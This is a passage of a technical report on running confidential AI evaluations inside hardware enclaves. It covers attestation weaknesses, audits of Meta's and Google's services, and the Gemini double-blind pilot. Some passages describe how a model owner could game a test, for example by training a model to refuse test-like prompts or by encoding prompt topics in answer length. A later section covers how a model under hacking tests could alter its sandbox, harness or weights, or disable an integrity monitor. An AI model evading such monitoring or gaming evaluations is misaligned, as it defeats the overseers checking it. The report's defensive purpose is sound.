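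Hess and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which an engineer alters the bootloader to compare only the first 4 bytes of each boot file's hash instead of all 32. The engineer slips this change into a legitimate update, and Meta publishes the new image's measurement as approved. An ordinary computer can then find a malicious initramfs that passes the check in about 2³² (4 billion) attempts, compared with about 2²⁵⁶ for the full hash. That initramfs gives the engineer full control of a CVM that passes attestation.

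Meta now builds its images automatically from recorded sources, which makes such a change harder to hide from its own staff. But the images still weren't fully reproducible at the final review.

### TDX and an H100 on Google Cloud

Census Labs (2025), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, tested Google Cloud machines that combined Intel TDX with an H100 and were still in private preview. Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU didn't work on them because of compatibility problems, so the team joined the two attestations by hand:

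1. The client sent a nonce to a server program in the CVM. The program returned a certificate and a TDX quote that contained the nonce and the certificate's hash.
2. The client verified the quote and used the certificate to open an encrypted connection to the same program.
3. The program chose another nonce, obtained the GPU's attestation and sent the client NVIDIA's signed result.

The CPU's quote contained nothing about the GPU, and the client didn't choose the GPU's nonce. The client could have ruled out a GPU result that was old or came from another machine only if the CPU measurements covered both the server program and the NVIDIA driver. But the team installed the driver with a script at first boot, so the launch measurement didn't cover it. Census Labs recommends dm-verity or a similar method to cover the driver but doesn't describe using one in the test, so the test probably doesn't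 show that the CPU and GPU were in the same machine.

The team also tried to establish which software the CPU's measurements stood for:

| Component | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Intel's enclave for signing quotes | The team rebuilt it from source and got the same hash |
| Kernel, initramfs and command line | The team predicted the runtime register's value correctly |
| Google's guest firmware | Google's tool reproduced the measurement, but the source code was closed |
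| Intel's TDX module | Intel offered no way to reproduce the build |

Census Labs writes that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation key, so Intel could sign an altered quote that would still have valid certificates. There is no sign that Intel has done this, but the Ritual engineer's worry about secret legal demands is more plausible if Intel has a key it could be made to hand over.

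The team also found a bug in Intel's verification service and advises users to compare Intel's token with the original quote. An NVIDIA driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the CVM, so an evaluator who requires the latest driver should test it first.

It is unclear whether Google has since made Intel's combined check work or published its firmware's source code. Evaluators planning to use Google Cloud should ask about both.

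### How much an audit can establish

The WhatsApp audits found problems that can't be found by reading a specification, such as missing GPU attestation and a failed check that didn't stop the service. Their findings differed a good deal, although both teams reviewed the same service in the first half of 2025. heise online's *Writing Help* adds the findings to get 49 vulnerabilities, which counts some twice. The table compares the two audits' ratings for some of the main problems.

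| Problem | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmeasured configuration file | High | Low |
| Patch level not checked against the certificate | High | Low |
| Approved images never expire | Informational | Medium |
| Length of answers visible | Low | Informational |
| Malicious ACPI tables | High | Not listed |
| No GPU attestation | High | Not listed |
| Network card supplied by the host | Not listed | Medium |

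Part of the difference comes from the rating scales. Bakos Lang and colleagues combine a problem's severity with how hard it is to exploit, while Hess and colleagues rate the two separately. Timing may also matter, because Meta was changing the system during the reviews. But the teams understood some problems differently. Bakos Lang and colleagues worried that the host could use the configuration file to change network addresses and ports, while Hess and colleagues realised that the host could use it to run code. Each team also listed problems that the other didn't, so a third team would probably have found more.

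The ratings also reflect the risk to WhatsApp users, which can differ from the risk to an evaluator. Meta left eight low-severity or informational issues unresolved, and two of them could expose test prompts.

Network traffic can reveal the length of a model's answers, just as PCIe traffic can. Hess and colleagues point out that Meta could train a model to add many invisible characters whenever a message contains certain keywords. A model's owner could use the same method to learn which topics a private test covers, unless the agreed software pads the answers to hide their length.

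The other is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. It runs on the CPU, and its memory access pattern depends on the text. A malicious host might be able to identify tokens by watching the CPU's cache, though the auditors didn't try this. They suggest tokenising messages on the user's phone instead. An evaluator could tokenise its prompts before encrypting them, if the owner shares the tokeniser.

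An audit's scope can also exclude the parts that matter most to an evaluator. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 100-person-day review by NCC Group of a Google service that processes data from users' phones. The review covered the overall design, the encrypted connections and several server programs, but excluded the underlying AMD confidential-computing platform. It also provides no evidence about NVIDIA's attestation, because the service runs its models on Google's TPU chips.

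The reviewers had to take some of Google's claims on trust. Google showed them over a shared screen that crashing programs didn't save their memory, and they couldn't confirm that only three programs handled raw user data. They concluded that the service protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose the data. An evaluator testing Gemini on Google's servers would worry about Google itself as the attacker.

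Meta and Google commissioned these reviews of their own services. The auditors still reported serious problems, but the client influences the scope, the time available and what is published. An evaluator could avoid some of this influence by choosing the auditors and agreeing the scope with the owner before the test.

Audits also go out of date. Hess and colleagues reviewed the service while Meta was still developing it, and recommended further reviews as it changed. Attestation can help if the auditors publish the measurement of the image they examined. The evaluator can then check whether the server is running that image and, if it isn't, ask for a review of the changes.

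## Trials of model evaluation inside enclaves

Since 2024, a few groups have built and tested enclave systems specifically for outside evaluations, mostly using public models and data in place of private ones. The most realistic trial came in 2026, when two evaluators tested a private Google model with prompts that Google wasn't supposed to see.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined ran a trial with staff from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It was a rehearsal that used only public material, with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's private tests.

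The enclave was a machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud with AMD SEV-SNP and an H100. The partners coordinated through PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for working on data that its owner doesn't hand over. Each organisation put its real asset on its own server, next to a mock version with the same format and invented contents. A researcher could write the test code using only the mock versions. Both organisations then read and signed the code, and the real assets moved to the enclave over an encrypted connection. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation.

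Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on one call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time deciding what to run. A real evaluation would probably take much longer to agree on, because GPT-2 and five public rows of data gave lawyers and security teams little to worry about. The 71 seconds are also no guide to the speed of a confidential GPU, because the workload was tiny and the software immature.

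The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer with a secret design wouldn't accept. Participants also found the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates. An icon would be convenient, but it could hide the same problems as an overall attestation status.

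### What a benchmark costs without a GPU

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three standard benchmarks in an enclave that had no GPU. They used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, and Llama 3.1 8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they quantised it, which means that they rounded each weight to a shorter number, here about 4 bits long. They ran 500 prompts per benchmark and compared the enclave with three unprotected machines:

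| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, NVIDIA L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the figures in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that compares the GPU with the four-core machine without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). At these speeds, a test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

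Most of that gap comes from the lack of a GPU. The enclave ran only 10% slower than the same four cores without an enclave, and it cost 2.2 times as much mainly because the user must rent a larger machine, part of which stays outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to bring the overhead down to about five times, and later benchmarks of CC mode found far smaller losses. Their cost figures are therefore out of date, though their protocol is still relevant.

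In the protocol, the enclave receives the encrypted model from its owner and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, hashes the model, the test code and the data, and signs a statement that ties those hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log, where readers can check that the score came from that model file even if they have never dealt with the owner or the auditor.

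The published pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the score unsigned. If an implementer copied it literally, somebody could replace the score without invalidating the signature. The omission is probably a slip, because the accompanying text includes the score in the signed statement.

The prototype also relies on Amazon for both the cloud and the hardware that signs the statement, so an evaluator lacks the protection that a separate chip maker would provide. The Gemini pilot a year later concentrated trust in a similar way.

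### Two private prompt sets for Gemini

Google DeepMind announced the pilot in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has seen its benchmark with a student who has seen the exam questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, there were two evaluations, one after the other. The participants had these roles:

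| Participant | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Owned the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Google Cloud | Ran the server and verified its attestation |
| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft |
| MLCommons, an industry consortium for AI benchmarks | Supplied the first prompt set |
| AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing | Ran the first evaluation |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran the second evaluation with its own prompts |

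The first prompt set came from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. MLCommons keeps part of the benchmark in reserve, and no model had processed those prompts before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts' suppliers worked under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with its own working groups. The Singapore institute's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

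The server was a TDX virtual machine with one 80-gigabyte H100, running in Confidential Space, Google's managed container service. MLCommons had already used it to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, where Google's own server program answered prompts over Unix domain sockets, which let programs on one computer communicate without a network. One GPU was enough because Flash Lite was the lightest model in Google's 2025 series, though Google describes it as "frontier class".

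Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner prepares the weights and the inference code, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special privileges.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions. They can skip this when the model has a standard interface.
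5. Both upload their private assets and their code, with secret passages redacted if necessary.
6. Each reviews the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they chose.

The prompts reach the enclave in step 5, before the evaluator approves the owner's code in step 6. PySyft is supposed to keep the code from running until then. An evaluator could avoid relying on that safeguard by reviewing the code before releasing the key to its prompts.

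In Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method, only total scores leave the enclave. In the pilot, however, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. This is better for a safety test because people can check borderline answers, and Google discloses little because any customer can get answers from the same model. OpenMined writes that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

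The paper doesn't report scores, the number of prompts or how long the runs took. Its overhead figure, "less than 5%", comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and the report on the 2024 trial quotes the same figure. Neither trial compared the same work with and without CC mode. The ETH Zurich benchmark of the H100 found a loss of 4 to 8%.

Legal agreements and code review took more effort than computation, as they had in 2024. Trask and colleagues now consider this effort the main obstacle to such evaluations. Governments are interested in reducing it. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations with confidential models, data or benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

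### Approving code without reading all of it

Inference code can contain trade secrets, so an owner may refuse to show all of it to an evaluator. But the evaluator has to know that the code won't copy the prompts out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model's owner redacts the passages of code that reveal its design. A program called syft-restrict then confirms that the redacted passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This is possible because even a secret model's code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which are public functions in open-source libraries like PyTorch and JAX. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring method from the owner in the same way.

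A redacted passage of code that multiplies the prompt's numbers by a secret matrix would pass, because matrix multiplication is on the list of allowed operations. If the passage also sent the prompt to a logging server, it would fail, and the evaluator would learn this without seeing the redacted code.

The list has to be strict because general-purpose libraries also contain functions that write files or load further code. Even a perfect list wouldn't stop hidden arithmetic from encoding a prompt's topic in the length of the answer, so the evaluator would still need to pad the answers.

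A list of harmless functions also protects the secrecy of the prompts better than the validity of the score. Using only permitted arithmetic, an owner could build a small classifier that recognises test-like prompts and makes the model refuse them. The owner could also train this behaviour into the weights, which nobody outside the company can inspect either. An evaluator might detect this by comparing the enclave's answers with the public product's on prompts the evaluator doesn't mind revealing.

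Thijsman and colleagues took another approach with 2cVM, which lets the code stay secret but limits what it can do. It sets rules, which the parties can verify, for how each party's programs may interact and how data may leave during and after a run. Thijsman and colleagues contrast 2cVM with Cocos AI, a platform for joint machine learning that uses a manifest of the datasets, algorithms and participants. The manifest can be part of the attestation, but it doesn't control how data moves between programs, so two programs in the same enclave could still collude or leak data.

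An evaluator can review I/O limits of this kind more easily than a large inference program. The agreed software could give the owner's program a single channel to the test program and no access to the network or permanent storage. The evaluator would then need to inspect only the software that enforces those limits.

### Three gaps in the Gemini pilot

Trask and colleagues admit that the pilot fell short of their own design in three ways:

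| Gap | What the evaluator can still check | What it has to accept from Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some inference code was closed | Whether the file matches an agreed hash | That the code doesn't leak prompts or distort answers |
| Nobody else can reproduce the guest system's builds | The source code and Google's published measurements | That those measurements come from that source |
| Google's services sign and verify the attestation | Google's signature on the verdict | That the verdict is true |

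The team judged that running Gemini with only open-source functions would take too much engineering. Part of the inference code therefore remained closed, and neither inspection nor the list of permitted functions covered it. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. This gap doesn't affect the evidence that the chips are genuine and in CC mode, and a hash of the program would still show that nobody had swapped it for another version.

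However, the privacy of the prompts now depends on how the enclave restricts the closed code. Programs written for production often record requests or send usage statistics, so the code could leak prompts unintentionally. If the enclave blocks all outbound communication, these records disappear when it shuts down. Trask and colleagues write that an enclave's applications need their outbound messaging removed or constrained, but they don't describe the pilot's network rules. Using Unix domain sockets for the prompts doesn't by itself prevent a program from also opening a network connection.

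Confidential Space's operating system is open source, Google publishes reference values for it, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build needs Google's private signing keys, so an outsider can't reproduce the same file. An evaluator can still establish that the machine runs a system Google released and that the published source looks safe, but can't confirm that the system was built from that source. Meta's images had the same weakness. This gap is narrower than the first, because a false build would have to get past the outside validation and might affect Google's other customers too. Google could probably close it by publishing the image before signing, so that others could reproduce everything except the signature.

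In the pilot, Google both signed and verified the attestation report, which is the most serious gap for an evaluator who distrusts Google. In Trask and colleagues' general design, every participant verifies the chip maker's signature and the measurements for itself, with no central service. If Google's service approved a false report, the evaluator would have no independent evidence about the chips, their mode, the software or the encryption key, and its other checks would use information that Google supplied.

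Google owned the model, operated the server and issued the verdict, so it could have approved an ordinary machine without involving Intel or NVIDIA. The argument that an operator can't cheat without the chip maker's help therefore doesn't apply here. The paper lists NVIDIA's attestation software among the components but doesn't explain how the team linked the GPU's evidence to the CPU's.

An evaluator could close this gap by getting the original TDX quote and the GPU's report, each with its own nonce, and checking them on its own computer. Census Labs obtained TDX quotes from Google Cloud machines, so the hardware can do this. Google would have to let the agreed software in Confidential Space pass the evidence on.

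How much these gaps matter depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. The pilot gave good protection against another cloud customer, or a Google engineer with access to the host but not to the attestation service or the builds. It also made an accidental leak much less likely than the public interface would, provided the closed code could not send data out of the enclave. It gave much less protection against Google deciding, as a company, to read the prompts.

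Isaac and colleagues nevertheless write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they don't mention the gaps in their announcement. More accurately, Google had no ordinary access to the prompts and would probably have had to cheat to get them.

The pilot was also an easier test for the model's owner than for the evaluators. The weights stayed in Google's cloud, so Google didn't have to trust an enclave on anybody else's server. A trial on another company's cloud would show whether a developer is willing to trust an enclave there.

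### If the model changes its own sandbox

Trask and colleagues speculate that, during tests of a model's hacking skills, an enclave would halt if the model changed its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the program that gives the model tasks and carries out its actions).

But their own paper warns that an administrator could change the code of a badly configured enclave unnoticed, and so could a model. The result depends on what the model changes:

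| Change | Effect on a TDX machine with an H100 |
| --- | --- |
| A file on a disk protected by dm-verity | The kernel refuses to write it, and no measurement changes |
| The harness while it runs in memory | No measurement changes |
| The weights in GPU memory | No measurement changes, because neither chip's report covers them |
| A new program that the model starts | A runtime register changes if the agreed software records new programs |

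In the first case, the read-only disk provides the protection. In the last case, the changed register doesn't stop anything by itself. Someone has to request a new report, notice the difference and act on it.

A program inside the enclave could hash the harness and the weights every few minutes and shut the machine down if they changed. It would miss a change that the model reversed between two checks, and a model that gained control of the operating system could disable the program or make it report the old hash. It would be safer for the evaluator to decide from outside the enclave whether the run continues. The evaluator could release the tasks in encrypted batches and withhold the next key if a new attestation report looked wrong, though the model could continue with the batch it already had.

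An enclave also makes it harder to monitor the model during a test. Its encryption is supposed to stop outsiders from reading its memory, so they can't watch what the model is doing unless the agreed software sends them a record. The operator can still switch the machine off but may not know when to. For a dangerous test, the two parties should therefore agree on a live record of the model's actions, along with a closed network and a read-only disk.

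### Which weights took the test

Trask and colleagues don't publish a hash of the weights from their pilot, so readers have only Google's word that they were those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

A hash of the weights file, announced by the owner before the test, would be better evidence. The agreed software computes its own hash as it receives the weights. If the two match, the evaluator knows that the announced file was in the machine, without having seen the weights. If the owner loads a more cautious variant of the model instead, the hashes differ and the evaluator can stop the test.

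The agreed software also has to make sure that the model answering the prompts is the one it hashed, because the inference program could otherwise load a second file after the hash is computed. An owner could still try many variants by announcing a hash for each, so the evaluator should publish the number of runs along with the scores.

The signed evidence from the test doesn't show which model the public uses, because the product runs on other servers that the evidence doesn't cover. The owner could submit one model for testing and serve a different one to its customers.

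Even an honest owner may have trouble matching the hashes. Companies often quantise a model or rearrange its file to serve it more cheaply, and either change produces a different hash. Identical weights can also behave differently with a different system prompt (the owner's standing instructions to the model), safety filter or sampling settings, so the evaluator would want the commitment to cover those too.

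Schnabl and colleagues extend their protocol to the public version of the model, which also runs in an enclave. The enclave fetches the audit's signed statement from the log, hashes the weights that the owner loads and shuts down if they don't match. With each answer, the user gets a signed record linking it to the model and its audit score. This covers only users who receive and check these records. The owner could still send everyone else to ordinary servers, and running an entire popular service in enclaves would be a much bigger commitment than running one test.

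In the paper's scheme, an enclave can also quantise the model itself and sign a statement containing the hashes of both versions, so the owner can have the smaller version audited and serve the full one. The statement is proof of where the smaller version came from, but not that the two behave alike. In the paper's results, the quantised Llama scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, against 58.9% for the full-precision version on a GPU, although the context size also differed. The rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Evaluators measuring a model's capabilities should therefore test the version that people will use.

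### Certificates that people can check later

In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators took part while the enclave was running. A regulator or customer may want to check a result months later, when the machine no longer exists. Two projects from 2026 produce evidence for such later checks.

*Cove*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents a framework for joining separate attested computations into workflows that others can reuse. It addresses the problem that every group so far has built its own protocol for its own kind of audit, so each new combination of parties and secrets needs a new chain of trust. In a *Cove* workflow, one stage might run a benchmark on a private model, and a later stage could use the signed result without rerunning the benchmark.

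The paper describes three uses: a confidential benchmark, a service whose answers come with evidence of the model's tested capabilities, and a check in which two parties verify each other's capabilities. The team published the code and ran the confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel TDX, using the dstack toolkit on a commercial cloud. This shows that the approach works for one of the uses, but the other two are more ambitious. dstack also supports H100 and Blackwell GPUs in CC mode, so larger models should be possible. However, the applications that the TEE.fail researchers deceived were also built on dstack, and a workflow with several attested stages can't be trusted if the keys behind any stage are compromised.

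Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, built a more general certification service at Nokia Bell Labs. It can certify a property of a private dataset, model or piece of software, such as a benchmark score. The service has two parts. A small controller runs in an Intel SGX enclave, and the heavy work takes place in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with an H100, on Azure. The process goes like this:

1. The controller creates a key pair when it starts, and its attestation report includes a hash of the public key.
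2. It sets up the virtual machine, which nobody else can administer, and checks its attestation.
3. The asset's owner uploads the asset and a public program that computes the property.
4. The virtual machine runs the program without network access and returns the result, with hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs.
5. The controller signs all of this with its private key.

A later reader checks the controller's attestation report, takes the public key from the certificate and verifies the signature, even if the enclave is no longer running. The design also narrows the gap between what is measured at launch and what runs later, because only the controller can install anything on the virtual machine, and the controller's measurement covers the installation code.

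Twelve public assets were certified as examples. Running GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, on a language model with 135 million parameters took an hour and five minutes, used about 119 watt-hours, and produced a 25-kilobyte certificate. Checking the accuracy of a small text classifier took 11 minutes. The longest job, an analysis of 6.2 gigabytes of program code, took almost three hours. The same jobs weren't run without enclaves, so these figures can't be used to work out how much time or energy the protection added. The models were also thousands of times smaller than the largest ones an evaluator might want to test.

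The certificate can include the server's approximate location, which the service estimates partly from how long signals take to reach known computers around the world. The estimate is accurate enough to suggest a country but not to distinguish a guarded data centre from a laboratory across the street, so it doesn't replace the location proofs an evaluator needs against interposers.

CACTEE would need changes before two parties could use it for a double-blind test. In the published workflow, one owner uploads all the inputs, but an evaluation also involves a second party with its own secrets. Akkus and Rimac describe attesting the controller and the virtual machine through Microsoft's service, but not checking the H100's own report. They also assume that the enclaves haven't been broken and that the asset's owner doesn't collude with whoever runs the service. An attacker who used WireTap to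 extract an SGX signing key could forge the controller's report and certify any score.

Long-lived certificates make a stolen key more useful. Someone who reads a certificate a year later did not supply its nonce, so an attacker who extracts the key in the meantime can invent a test and backdate it. CACTEE's certificates can include a timestamp, but the attacker could forge that too. An independent public log, like the one Schnabl and colleagues use, would help because it records when each certificate first appeared. Readers could then reject any certificate logged after the key was known to have leaked, but they could not rule out a forgery by an attacker who already had the key on the day of the supposed test.
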